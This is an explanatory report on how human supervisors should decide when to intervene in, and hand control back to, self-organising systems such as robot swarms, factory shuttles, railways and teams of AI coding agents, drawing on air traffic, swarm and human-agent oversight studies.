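Under management by exception, a supervisor leaves routine work to others and acts only when something unusual happens. Dekker and Woods trace the idea to the management theorist Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 wanted an assistant to go through every report and pick out the especially good and bad results before the manager saw it. In automated systems, a computer does this screening.

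In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed a system called free flight, in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would step in only when pilots could not resolve a conflict or the airspace became too crowded.

No such system existed, so Dekker and Woods invented incidents that could happen in one. They brought together four air traffic controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience, a pilot and an airline dispatcher. The participants studied mock pages from future handbooks, then gathered around a static radar picture and worked through each problem aloud, with no time limit. The researchers filmed and transcribed the sessions.

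In the paper's most detailed incident, an aircraft loses radio contact near two crossing streams of traffic. Its altitude reporting and collision avoidance equipment may have failed too. It has just reported that it is starting to climb, and nobody knows whether it will continue to its home base or land at the nearest suitable airport.

The controllers could not agree on what the aircraft would do. They then considered a series of interventions, each weaker than the last:

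- They could take control of all the incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart. One controller objected that this would be "a mad scramble", and another that the spacing might be twice what was needed.
- They could ask all pilots to announce their manoeuvres in advance. One controller expected to be too busy with the emergency to listen.
- They could take control of only the aircraft at the front. But nobody would know what the aircraft behind them were going to do, and one controller warned that "you can actually make it worse".
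- They could warn everyone about the silent aircraft, but they could not say where it was heading.

Eventually one controller asked, "do we have to do anything?" Another pointed out that the incoming pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their own displays.

Dekker and Woods conclude that the controllers faced three connected decisions: when to intervene, how many aircraft to control, and how much authority to take from each. A controller who steps in early does not yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so has to restrict many of them. This adds work, reduces airspace capacity, and imposes restrictions that pilots see no reason for. A controller who waits knows more but has time to give detailed instructions to only a few aircraft, while the others remain free to manoeuvre in the same airspace.

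The study involved a small group discussing an imaginary system, so it cannot show how often real controllers would face the dilemma. But other incidents in the series, such as thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, showed the same connection between the three decisions. The experienced controllers' failure to agree is also more striking because they had unlimited time to think.

An alarm with a fixed threshold either sounds before anyone can tell whether it matters, if the threshold is low, or leaves the supervisor to take over a situation that is already deteriorating, if it is high. Dekker and Woods would rather have the automation continuously report how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that the supervisor can ask about a growing difficulty before it becomes an emergency. On the railway, a useful measure might be how many times the trains have to change their choices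 before they agree.

Supervisors may not learn the right moment from experience either. Practitioners told Dekker and Woods that a late intervention often feels like a close call, so people step in earlier the next time. But stepping in early removes the evidence of whether it was necessary, and people may then drift back to stepping in late until the next scare.

### When a swarm does better without a new command

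Waiting gives the supervisor more evidence, and it can also make the command work better. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, use the term neglect benevolence for the idea that a system may perform better if the operator waits for some time between commands. Fan-out is based on the opposite assumption, that a robot performs worse the longer a person neglects it.

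Suppose an operator tells four robots to go north, and they misread the direction by −30, −10, +20 and +40 degrees. If they compare headings and take the average, they all end up only 5 degrees off course. But if the operator sends a correction before they finish averaging, each robot misreads the new command too, and the group starts to spread out again.

*Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) defines neglect benevolence more formally. For a given swarm behaviour, command, goal and performance measure, a state is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state makes performance worse. In one example, the best time to tell a swarm to change formation is after 20.6 seconds, and 10 seconds is too early. In another, an immediate command splits the swarm and only four robots reach the goal, while a later command gets every robot there.

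Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems, in which doubling an input doubles its effect, and they wrote an algorithm that finds the best time to give a command. Factory shuttles that choose between robots are not linear, so a designer would have to find their settling time by simulation.

*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea with 21 people, who each guided 40 simulated robots in a search for 40 targets. The robots misread directions and averaged their headings with their neighbours', much like the four in the example. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so keeping the swarm together mattered. Every participant did the task without a communication delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and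 with the same delay plus a display that predicted the robots' positions.

| Average | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity (higher means harder to split) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

People who had to wait to see the effect of a command gave fewer commands, and their swarms stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues see this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. But participants found the most targets when there was no delay, which was also when they gave the most commands. A better-connected swarm is only useful if it helps with the task, and here it did not clearly help.

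The delay also gave people an outdated picture of the swarm, which could have hidden a benefit of waiting. When they had the predictive display to compensate for the delay, they gave about a third fewer commands than people with no delay and found almost as many targets. Many of the extra commands given without a delay may therefore have achieved little. A better test would ask some participants to wait between commands without delaying the signals.

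Participants in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) learned to approximate the best moment to change a swarm's formation, and it helped to show them how far the robots had come towards agreement. But in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* (Li, Nam and colleagues), people's commands almost always came too early.

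Li and colleagues also tested a program that helped people plan a sequence of swarm behaviours. The 11 participants who had it used it for only about a quarter of their sequences, perhaps because it could take eight seconds to respond and sometimes seemed not to account for obvious obstacles. This suggests that supervisors may ignore advice that is slow or hard to understand, but the study didn't test automatic timing, because participants had to choose the timings themselves.

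### A model for taking control from an AI agent

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) treat taking over and handing back control as a single problem. Their model has one AI agent working on one project, such as a piece of software. Either the human directs the work with the AI's help, or the AI works alone. The decisions in the model are how quickly to switch from one mode to the other and, when the human is in charge, what work to do and how much effort to spend on checking.

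The model counts two kinds of incident. In a state incident, the AI has something wrong about the project, for example when it reports that a setup step is missing although the step is there. In an action incident, it tries something that cannot work, such as opening a file at the wrong location. Each incident makes further incidents more likely for a while:

incident rate = baseline rate + the fading effects of all past incidents

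Statisticians call this a Hawkes process. The model is designed to maximise project quality minus the costs of operation, checking, switching and erratic results.

In the model, a learning program is trained on simulated projects and decides when to switch control using scores that summarise recent incidents, rather than a simple rule such as "take over after three incidents". Suppose a score rises by 1 with each incident and halves every ten minutes. If incidents happened ten minutes ago, five minutes ago and just now, the score is 0.5 + 0.71 + 1, or about 2.2. After 30 quiet minutes it falls to 0.28. The actual program uses 20 such scores for each kind of incident, fading at different speeds. In a sample run, incidents made the program switch to the human more urgently. During quiet periods under human control, it reduced checking and became readier to give control back.

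The program sets the rate of switching rather than the exact moment of each switch. At a rate of two an hour, the average wait is 30 minutes, and the chance of a switch within ten minutes is only 28%. The program therefore can't replace an emergency stop, and Yan and colleagues point out that critical incidents may need an immediate override outside the model.

Yan and colleagues found evidence that incidents cluster in logs of AI coding agents. They tested their predictions on 78 sessions that contained 52 incidents. Including past incidents better predicted when incidents would happen, a gain equivalent to giving each observed incident about 21% more likelihood. It also helped to predict failures in a second dataset of 950 runs. But the analyses were exploratory and the incident labels were provisional. Clustering also does not prove that one error causes the next, because a hard stretch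 of work could produce several errors independently.

The results on control come entirely from simulation. This table shows the score for the model's overall aim, where higher is better:

| Policy | AI in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Learned switching, with incident scores | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching, without incident scores | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| No switching | −98.1 | −96.0 |

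Switching control using the incident scores did best, regardless of who started in control. But when the human started in control, switching without the scores did worse than never handing over, so badly timed handovers can do more harm than good.

The best policy also depended heavily on how strongly incidents led to more incidents. When the AI started in control, the human was in charge 46% of the time at the standard strength, less than 1% at half that strength, and 74% at one and a half times that strength. So a designer with only a rough estimate of this strength cannot rely on the model for a staffing plan.

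The model assumes that the supervisor sees incidents promptly and that checking makes further incidents less likely but no less severe. It also has only one AI agent, so taking control never disturbs neighbouring agents, whereas in a self-organising system it often would. The model therefore has no equivalent of the load model's *k*, the number of new exceptions that each intervention causes. One idea that still applies to self-organising systems is that it may be worth keeping control for a while after a cluster of incidents, even if everything looks normal again.

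### From trigger to hand-back

The procedure below combines these findings. No one has tested it as a whole.

1. **Trigger.** The supervisor steps in only if the agents cannot settle the problem, or if he or she knows something important that they do not.
2. **Waiting time.** The supervisor gives the agents time to settle, but not so long that it becomes too late to act.
3. **Smallest sufficient action.** The supervisor affects as few agents as possible and takes as little of their freedom as will solve the problem.
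4. **Expiry.** Every intervention ends at a set event or time, except for protective limits that would be dangerous to lift automatically.
5. **Hand-back check.** The supervisor confirms that the agents can take over, and then leaves them alone long enough to settle.

Suppose a railway uses the negotiation scheme described above. A passenger on a regional train needs an ambulance, which is waiting at the next station. The train will reach a busy junction in 14 minutes, and the dispatcher wants it to go first.

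The trigger is sound because the other trains cannot get information about the passenger. A late train alone would not justify stepping in, since trains routinely negotiate about delays. This step fails when the dispatcher treats every deviation from the timetable as an exception, or when an important exception never produces an alert.

To find out how long to wait, the dispatcher can work backwards:

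longest wait = time until harm − time to give the command − time for it to take effect

Giving the command takes two minutes. The next round may then take five minutes to start and the trains four more to finish it, so the dispatcher can wait 14 − 2 − 5 − 4 = 3 minutes before acting. That may be long enough to see whether the current round already lets the regional train go first.

This step fails if the dispatcher waits for certainty and misses the deadline. It also fails if the dispatcher sees no immediate change after the command and sends another before the first has taken effect. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests judging whether a robot swarm is ready for a new command by the time since the last one, how accurately the robots are following their direction and how well they are staying together. A dispatcher could similarly check whether the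 traffic plan is still changing a lot from round to round.

The gentlest action would be to raise the cost of delay for the regional train and let the other trains take this into account, but that might be too weak. In the Italian simulations, the train with the higher delay cost went first in only 46% of close encounters, the same share as under a central program that ignored these costs. The dispatcher could instead fix the order at this one junction and let the trains negotiate everything else. Closing the junction to all other trains would also work, but it would delay many of them unnecessarily.

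An action that is too small may force the dispatcher to intervene again, and one that is too narrow can leave controlled and free agents in each other's way, as the air traffic controllers feared. If there is time, a simulation can reveal both problems. Dekker and Woods mention an often overlooked alternative from one of their incidents, in which controllers found it easier to tell aircraft in general where not to go than to tell each one where to go.

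The regional train's priority should end when it has cleared the junction. But if the train breaks down before it gets there, the other trains could be stuck waiting for it. The order therefore also needs a time limit, perhaps 20 minutes, after which the trains negotiate priority at the junction again unless the dispatcher renews the order. The limit can run out while the reason for the intervention still exists, so a warning a few minutes beforehand would give the dispatcher time to decide whether to renew.

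Before handing back the junction, the dispatcher checks that the regional train is clear, that the trains have an up-to-date traffic report and that their next plan contains no clashes. The dispatcher then lets the trains complete a full round without new commands. If the dispatcher hands back the junction too early, the same problem may return and control may pass back and forth.

One safeguard is to make the condition for handing control back stricter than the condition for taking it. With the incident score from the earlier example, a supervisor could take control when the score rises above 2 and hand it back when the score falls below 0.5. A score of 2.2 would take about 21 quiet minutes to fall that far. The designer would have to choose the two thresholds by simulation.

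A supervisor who controls many agents also has to decide how many to hand back at once. Hunt and colleagues suggest giving people extra robots gradually but taking robots away in large steps, to avoid the lingering workload that follows small reductions. But handing back many agents at once could be harder on them, because they all have to adjust at the same time.

### Control that never comes back

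An intervention can solve the problem and still do damage if nobody ends it. The dispatcher may forget the order at the junction, or go off duty without mentioning it. If this happens every week, the trains gradually lose the right to decide at one junction after another, without anyone intending it.

Some systems leave control with the user indefinitely by default. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) labels this strategy U and applies the label to a robot that cannot make its own decisions and performs worse when the user neglects it. An agent that could decide for itself will be just as dependent if a supervisor takes a decision away and never gives it back.

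People are also more likely to keep control when it is difficult to hand back. When Yan and colleagues raised the cost of switching in their simulations, whoever started with control tended to keep it. Real supervisors may do the same if returning control means filling in a long form, or if they expect to be blamed for what the agents do next. Success can also encourage supervisors to keep control, because when nothing goes wrong while they are in charge, they seem to be needed, even if the agents would have done equally well without them.

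The display should list every decision a human currently controls, with the person's name, the reason for the intervention, the start time and the expiry time. Renewing an intervention should take more effort than letting it end, and a second person should review it after two or three renewals.

While the supervisor is in control, the agents can also keep choosing actions without carrying them out. If their choices would have been as good as the supervisor's for several hours, there is little reason not to return control to them. If their choices would repeatedly have been worse, the designer should improve the agents or formally assign the decision to a person with the time and information to make it.

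## Giving people and agents a shared picture of the work

A supervisor who doesn't know what the agents are about to do can't tell when to step in and when to hand back control, and may mistake a sensible action for a fault. The supervisor in the opening example sent a shuttle back to an idle robot because the display did not show that a second shuttle was on its way there.

Expertise only partly solves this problem. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), by Naikar and colleagues, mentions cases in which Go and chess grandmasters could not tell in time whether a computer's move was ingenious or a mistake.

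A display can affect how often a supervisor overrides sound moves, as an invented example shows. Suppose the shuttles make 1,000 moves, of which 50 are faults. To a supervisor who sees only positions and queues, 40 of the faults look wrong, but so do 95 of the 950 sound moves. If the supervisor overrides every move that looks wrong, 95 of the 135 overrides (70%) are unnecessary. Now suppose the shuttles make the same moves, but the display also shows each shuttle's next destination. The same 40 faults look wrong, but only 19 sound moves do, so 19 of the 59 overrides (32%) are unnecessary.

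### What the display has to show

A destination is often enough to explain a move, but not always. The supervisor may need five kinds of information:

| Information | Example from the factory cell | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | Shuttle C carries a product that needs operation 1 | Sending it to a robot that cannot do the work |
| Next intended action | C is going to W7 | Correcting a problem that C is about to solve |
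| Reason | Another shuttle will reach the nearer robot first | Taking a detour for a fault |
| Confidence | W7 is only slightly better than W2 | Defending or fighting a choice that hardly matters |
| Likely effect of an intervention | Diverting C would delay it by 15 seconds | Creating a new queue |

The designer has to create some of this information. The shuttles in Valenciennes are purely reactive, so software would have to infer the reasons for their choices from the strength of each robot's signal. It could estimate confidence from the gap between the two strongest signals. In the earlier example with two robots, robot A's signal led by 6 to 5 for shuttle 1 and by 9 to 2 for shuttle 2. But the gap only measures how easily a shuttle's choice would change, and shuttle 2's gap would be just as wide if A were about to shut down for repairs.

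Showing everything at once would not work either, because five items per shuttle add up to 30 for six shuttles and 300 for sixty. A reasonable compromise is to show every shuttle's destination all the time, and the other items only when the supervisor selects a shuttle or something unusual happens.

### When the information does not fit the job

A Dutch railway simulation suggests that adding information can also make the job harder. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Lo, Kusumastuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of automatic train operation in which software drives the train between stations and a driver supervises. The 26 participants were 13 traffic controllers, who set routes and handle incidents; six network controllers, who replan and cancel trains over a larger area; and seven drivers.

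Each team handled a set of delays and then a disruption with today's trains. After lunch it repeated both scenarios with automatic trains. Participants rated their workload from 1 to 7.

| Average workload | Today's trains | Automatic trains |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic controllers, delays | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Network controllers, delays | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Traffic controllers, disruption | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers, disruption | 3.5 | 4.0 |

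The controllers' workload rose significantly in the delay scenario (p = 0.02) but not in the disruption. Trust in automation among all participants fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on a five-point scale (p = 0.045).

The extra work came from a mismatch between the new information and the controllers' procedures. Dutch traffic controllers normally handle a delay locally by changing when the system will set a train's route, without changing the planned times. Automatic trains follow the planned times, so network controllers had to replan the delayed trains. The traffic management system in the test neither detected conflicts nor suggested solutions. The controllers also plan to the minute, while the trains run to the second.

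This is good evidence that badly matched information can add work, but it does not isolate the effect of the display, because the procedures changed too. The fixed order of the sessions also complicates the comparison. Participants said the scenarios were easier the second time, which should have lowered their workload with automatic trains, but tiredness and simulator faults may have raised it. Several workload ratings were missing, and technical problems kept the researchers from analysing performance.

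A few drivers asked for a display of what the software was about to do, such as when it would brake. They expected to remain responsible for the train and could be blamed for the software's errors. Someone in that position has a strong reason to take over whenever they can't tell what the software will do next.

### Know-how and know-how-to-cooperate

A French air traffic project built its display around the way controllers already thought about traffic. In *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems*, Debernard, Guiost and colleagues (2009) distinguish two abilities that people and machines both need. Know-how is the ability to do one's own task. Know-how-to-cooperate is the ability to manage interference with others' goals and resources, and to act in a way that makes their work easier.

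A shuttle needs know-how to find a suitable robot, and know-how-to-cooperate to tell others where it is going and take their plans into account. Supervisors need both abilities. A super-controller may know every robot in the factory and still lack know-how-to-cooperate, because they move one shuttle without considering what the others are about to do.

This ability is hard to measure. Habib and colleagues measured it partly by asking students how much control they felt they had over the shuttles, but a super-controller may feel in control too. A better test might be to pause the cell and ask the supervisor where each shuttle will go next.

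A common work space combines the two abilities. It is a shared display of the process and of what each human and agent knows, intends and can do. In the air traffic project, it showed groups of aircraft in conflict, strategies for separating them, and the resulting instructions. If the strategy was to turn one aircraft behind another, for example, a support program called STAR calculated when to turn and by how many degrees.

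An earlier program resolved conflicts using its own strategy. Controllers had limited trust in it and wanted to be able to take conflicts back. With STAR, they chose the strategy and delegated the details. Before sending an instruction, STAR checked whether the new path would cause another conflict and, if so, warned the controllers by adding the other aircraft to the group on the display.

### Detecting and settling disagreements

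The procedure for using a common work space has three steps:

1. **Update.** People and agents add what they know, intend or have decided.
2. **Compare.** Each checks the shared picture against their own and looks for differences.
3. **Settle.** They find out why the pictures differ, then negotiate, accept or impose.

In a negotiation, the parties explain themselves and one of them changes its picture. Acceptance means adopting the other party's picture, perhaps because arguing would take too long. Imposition means insisting on one's own.

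Debernard and colleagues studied how six teams of three professional controllers did this in a simulator, before there was a support program. The controllers settled 58% of their disagreements by imposition, 23% by negotiation and 19% by acceptance. Imposition and acceptance take less effort in heavy traffic. Negotiation was mostly about strategy.

A designer should therefore expect supervisors to impose their decisions when they are busy. Software makes this more likely, because it is hard to build a program that can negotiate with a person. STAR offered a limited substitute for negotiation. Controllers could add a strategy, restrict where an aircraft might go, or tell STAR to ignore an aircraft they would handle themselves. STAR then calculated a new path within those limits.

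The controllers also volunteered information in 58% of the coded exchanges and asked for it in 15%. One team shared its view of the traffic early and had few disagreements later. Another said little at first and had to resolve disagreements when the aircraft were already close to conflict. Two teams are too few to prove a general rule, but they illustrate why agents should publish their intentions before a supervisor needs them.

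### Tests of the shared display

Six professional controllers, working in pairs, later tested the common work space with twice the usual number of aircraft. In each pair, a planning controller looked ahead for conflicts and a tactical controller gave instructions to aircraft. The pairs tried three arrangements: the display without STAR, STAR with the planner choosing strategies, and STAR with the tactical controller choosing them.

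The controllers reported a significantly heavier workload in the third arrangement than without STAR, but not when the planner chose the strategies. The division of work around a display may therefore matter as much as its contents. With only six people, though, the usual two-sided Wilcoxon test gives a significant result only if all six differ in the same direction. The controllers also found the interface awkward.

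The controllers used the display for 93% of conflicts but delegated only some of the work. Even when they gave STAR a solution, they often sent the aircraft back to its original route themselves. STAR waited to do this until aircraft were at least 12 nautical miles apart, while the standard was six. The controllers repeatedly overrode this cautious setting, and changing it would probably have prevented many of these interventions.

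Debernard and colleagues conclude that the platform offers an interesting way to handle more traffic. But every arrangement included the common work space, so the test cannot show that the shared display itself helped. In most cases, fuel use was 1% to 2% lower without STAR, probably because STAR uses a large safety margin.

Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues applied the same principles to a self-organising factory in 2017. *Human-machine cooperation to design Intelligent Manufacturing Systems*, which presents an earlier version of the work, explains that the designers used know-how and know-how-to-cooperate to divide tasks and help one operator and one self-organising system understand each other. It reports better overall performance and acceptability with the resulting assistance system.

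According to the abstract of their 2017 paper, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues tested an assistance system for the same two qualities. They call the first results "encouraging" in the paper's highlights. Neither abstract gives the number of participants or the size of the improvement, so these results are weak evidence on their own. The later experiment in the Valenciennes cell, with a different assistance system, found no significant gain in output or energy use.

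### Cognitive work analysis

Designers still need a way to decide what belongs on the display. Cognitive work analysis starts from the purposes and constraints of the work rather than from an ideal procedure or from what people do today. This suits systems that will face situations nobody has seen before. Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues list five stages, which could look like this in the factory cell:

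1. **Work domain analysis** identifies what the cell is for and what limits it, such as the production target, the energy limit and the operations each robot can perform.
2. **Control task analysis** identifies what has to happen in particular situations, such as replanning after a breakdown.
3. **Strategies analysis** compares ways to do it, such as changing the order of products, lowering a slider or diverting a shuttle.
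4. **Social organisation and cooperation analysis** examines how people and agents could share the work.
5. **Worker competencies analysis** identifies the skills that people need.

When a robot breaks down, changing the product mix can relieve the remaining robots better than controlling individual shuttles, so the display should compare demand with capacity. A designer would learn this in the third stage. One who stops after the second might conclude only that someone has to respond to the breakdown, and so give the supervisor a button for every shuttle.

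The fourth stage matters most for preventing super-control, but researchers have paid it less attention than the first two. Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues found that the method lacks a tool for specifying how a supervisor and a self-organising system should cooperate. The method can identify who might choose a shuttle's route, but it doesn't specify what information the supervisor and the system must exchange or what happens when they disagree. They suggest combining it with the principles of human-machine cooperation, which cover those questions.

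*Human-Machine Cooperation in Self-organized Production Systems* proposed using cognitive work analysis to combine the technical and human sides of design. The factory-cell experiment evaluated one assistance system designed with this method. It did not compare the method with another, so a weak result could be due to the method, how the team applied it or the test conditions.

### Coactive design

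Coactive design starts from what people and agents need from one another. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, describe three requirements:

- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge.
- **Predictability:** each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- **Directability:** each can influence the other, through anything from a command to a warning.

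These requirements apply in both directions. A shuttle should be able to take account of the supervisor's plans, and the supervisor should be able to respond to warnings from the shuttles.

Some dependencies are hard, which means the work cannot go ahead without help. Others are soft, which means help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable. To find them, designers break the work into tasks and list the abilities each task requires. They then ask who could perform it and who could support them, and repeat the analysis with different people or agents in the main role. A shortened version for one shuttle might look like this:

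| Ability needed | The shuttle | The supervisor's help | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense nearby robots' signals | Can do this alone | Not needed | Nothing extra |
| Choose a robot | Usually does well but can be short-sighted | Optional | A view of its next destination and a way to influence its choice |
| Respect the cell's energy limit | Cannot do this alone | Required | A forecast of energy use and sliders for the robots |
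| Avoid a robot due for repair | Does not know about the repair | Required | A way to mark the robot as closed so that shuttles respond |

Only two rows require the supervisor's help, and neither requires the supervisor to direct a shuttle. A designer who thought only about who has authority over shuttles might miss this.

Help can create new dependencies. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a guide dog helps a blind person find a way through the streets, but the person now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. In the factory cell, marking a robot as closed means someone must later reopen it. Johnson and colleagues also warn against sharing too much. They want designers to provide enough observability, predictability and directability for the relationships the designers have chosen to support.

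An earlier paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, also called *Coactive Design*, reports a pilot study of what teammates tell one another. Twelve people, in teams of two to eight, searched nine rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order. They could see only the room they were in. About 60% of their communication was updates on their progress or the blocks' locations, although they could have completed the task without them. When the order became more complicated, progress updates dominated.

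The pilot was small and included no software agents, but together with the air traffic study, it suggests that people coordinate largely by volunteering information. Agents that report only when asked would leave out much of what a human teammate provides.

Coactive design starts with a task analysis, so a designer could use the first three stages of cognitive work analysis and then switch to the coactive table. Johnson and colleagues illustrate their method with the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams competed on three tasks. The contest cannot isolate the effect of a design method, because the teams also differed in skills, software and preparation.

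### When roles change during the work

Both methods become harder to apply when nobody can list the roles in advance. Naikar and colleagues argue that common models of automation focus on one person, one machine and one narrow task. Real operations can involve many people and machines whose jobs affect one another. They cite field research on US Navy aircraft carriers. Without anyone planning the change, crews there moved from a formal hierarchy to flatter, informal arrangements in which who did which job depended on the situation.

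Naikar and colleagues therefore want designers to support collaboration instead of having people monitor machines and intervene when something goes wrong. People and AI systems might work on a task together or pass it between them as circumstances change. Designers would identify the limits that everyone must respect, such as safety rules and available resources, and allow different arrangements within them.

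A study they cite on military transport scheduling shows why this could help. The software's options were usually out of date because conditions or the commander's priorities had changed. When people could adjust the software's parameters and add their own options, they considered a wider range of solutions than they might have found alone.

Flexible roles also make super-control harder to recognise. A supervisor who takes over a shuttle may be adapting sensibly or starting to take over the whole cell, which is another reason for the display to list the decisions a human currently controls. Naikar and colleagues illustrate their approach with a hypothetical ambulance service but do not test it. They propose cognitive work analysis as the framework, so designers would still need to fill its gap in specifying cooperation.

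*Human-Agent Collectives*, a 2014 review by Jennings and colleagues, uses the term flexible autonomy for systems in which agents sometimes act alone and sometimes work under closer human guidance. In its disaster scenario, drones photograph an area without disturbing the rescuers, but ask for help if they have to manoeuvre in a tight space and interrupt if they find something important. Rescuers can change a proposed plan, and the agents then revise it until everyone agrees.

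The agents would have to reveal their actions and reasons, and the system would record where information came from and who made each decision. A supervisor could then check whether a warning came from a professional sensor or an unconfirmed message. The review presents most of this as research problems, including when users need control and when software should override them.

In *The Design of Self-Organizing Human-Swarm Intelligence*, Rockbach and Bennewitz treat the human, the swarm and the interface as one system, which they call a joint human-swarm loop. They say this system should balance central and decentralised control. Their proposed "swarm-amplified human" would make the swarm work like part of the person's low-level nervous system.

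A person connected to a swarm in this way might need to sense its overall state more than the intentions of single robots, much as people do not inspect the reason for each reflex. Rockbach and Bennewitz report a computational experiment in which a swarm using very simple rules could itself serve as a self-organising interface. The experiment supports the technical idea, but it does not show that a person could understand or control such a swarm.

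### Working through a disagreement

The following screen and timings are invented, but the robots' speeds and energy use come from the factory cell. The supervisor sees that shuttle C is about to pass W5, which is idle, and selects C:

| Shuttle C | |
|---|---|
| Present state | Needs operation 1; 20 seconds from W5 |
| Next intended action | Go to W7 and arrive in 30 seconds |
| Reason | Shuttle E will reach W5 in 15 seconds; W7 works twice as fast |
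| Confidence | Low: W7 would finish only 5 seconds sooner than W2 |
| Decision needed | Within 20 seconds, or C carries on |

C has updated the shared picture, and the supervisor has compared it with their own and found a difference. The supervisor selects the command that would send C to W5. Before the command takes effect, a simulation shows the result:

| Choice | C finishes operation 1 after | Energy for the operation |
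|---|---|---|
| Let C go to W7 | 40 seconds | 500 |
| Send C to W5 | 55 seconds | 375 |

C would reach W5 in 20 seconds but would have to wait until E finished at 35 seconds. If time matters most, the supervisor should accept C's choice. If the cell is close to its energy limit, saving 125 units may be worth the delay. The disagreement is then about priorities, and lowering W7's slider would make all the shuttles take the energy shortage into account.

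Suppose a technician has told the supervisor that W7 must stop in 35 seconds. C would arrive after 30 seconds and be halfway through its operation when the robot stopped. The simulation didn't account for this because nobody had entered the repair. Sending C to W5 would avoid the problem for C, but other shuttles might still head for W7.

The supervisor instead settles the disagreement by adding a fact the shuttles lacked, marking W7 as closed to new arrivals, and runs the simulation again. C now goes to W2, arrives after 25 seconds and finishes after 45. That is 10 seconds sooner than if the supervisor had sent it to W5, and the other shuttles also avoid W7.

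The preview should start automatically when the supervisor selects a command, because people may skip it if it takes extra work. Habib and colleagues found that the high scorers used the simulator more often and also reported a heavier workload. The workload figures are doubtful and the simulator may not be the cause, but the link is a reason to make previews easy to use.

The deadline on the screen also keeps a slow decision from blocking the cell, because C carries on if nobody answers by then. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier robot that worked in a similar way: it could ask a person whether it was looking at rocks, and decided for itself if no answer came in time. Carrying on would be a bad default if C were heading into an area where people were working, so the designer should make it stop in that case.

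A simulation can also be wrong about things it does include, such as travel times. The designer should compare its forecasts with what happens and show the usual error beside each forecast. If forecasts are often wrong by ten seconds, the supervisor should not override a shuttle to save a predicted five seconds.

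## Overseeing teams of AI agents and keeping the power to stop them

AI agents can also work in teams, for example to write software or plan a trip. Who decides what each agent does next determines whether the team's supervisor can become a super-controller in the same way as the factory cell's supervisor.

### Who divides the work

In a centrally run team, a coordinating program splits up the job, assigns the parts to agents and collects the results. In a self-organising team, the agents pick their own tasks, perhaps from a shared list, and adjust to one another. Coding agents can coordinate partly through the code itself. If one agent renames a function, the next agent to open the file finds the new name and uses it, much as an ant follows a trail without meeting the ant that laid it. Some teams mix the two approaches, with a program assigning the tasks and the agents debating their answers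 before returning them.

Suppose the supervisor of a self-organising team rewrites one agent's function by hand. Three other agents relied on the old version, so they change their own code. The supervisor mistakes some of these changes for errors and corrects them too, which starts the same cascade as in the factory cell. In a centrally run team, the supervisor can give the correction to the coordinating program, which then changes the plan for every agent concerned. A supervisor who bypasses the program and instructs the agents one by one may end up just as overworked, but this team had no benefits of self-organisation to lose.

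A designer who is unsure whether a team is centrally run can switch off the coordinating program in a trial. If the agents then wait for instructions, the team is centrally run.

### How developers oversee coding agents

Research on overseeing AI agents consists mostly of theory and artificial tasks, so for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee agents. All three researchers work at Microsoft. So did 12 of the developers, because people at other companies were reluctant to discuss confidential work. Sixteen developers used agents for their job several times a week, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. The interviews lasted about an hour each and covered what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, so the four kinds of oversight in the table partly reflect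 the questions.

| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control set in advance | Wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, ruled out certain code libraries | Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, wrote a key piece of code as a guide, cut the work into small tasks | They could not tell beforehand how much detail the agent needed |
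| Live monitoring | Glanced at logs, noticed when a run took unusually long | Correcting an agent in mid-run was unreliable, so one developer stopped it and started again |
| Later review | Read the changes, ran tests, asked the agent for fixes | They understood the agent's code less well than their own, and each fix needed another review |

One-off interviews cannot measure how the work grows over time, but when the developers described where it builds up, they talked most about reviewing the agents' work afterwards. Agents produce a lot of code, and an agent fixing one fault may change other parts of the program, so developers felt they had to review everything again after each fix.

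The arithmetic is the same as for overrides. If each review has a 50% chance of finding something to fix, a developer does two full reviews on average, and at 80% the average is five. If the agent could change only the faulty part, and checking that part took a fifth as long as a full review, the average would fall to the equivalent of 1.2 full reviews at 50% and 1.8 at 80%. Limiting what the agent can change can therefore save more time than reading faster.

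The interviews contain little evidence of people becoming super-controllers. The nearest case is a developer who described having to watch and criticise every step, "which is not scalable if I have to move fast". The developer then switched to settling the requirements, technical specification and plan before the agent wrote any code. Another developer reads and approves every line, because colleagues make decisions that depend on knowing exactly how the code works. This is close oversight, but the agent still decides how to write the code, and developers review their colleagues' work too.

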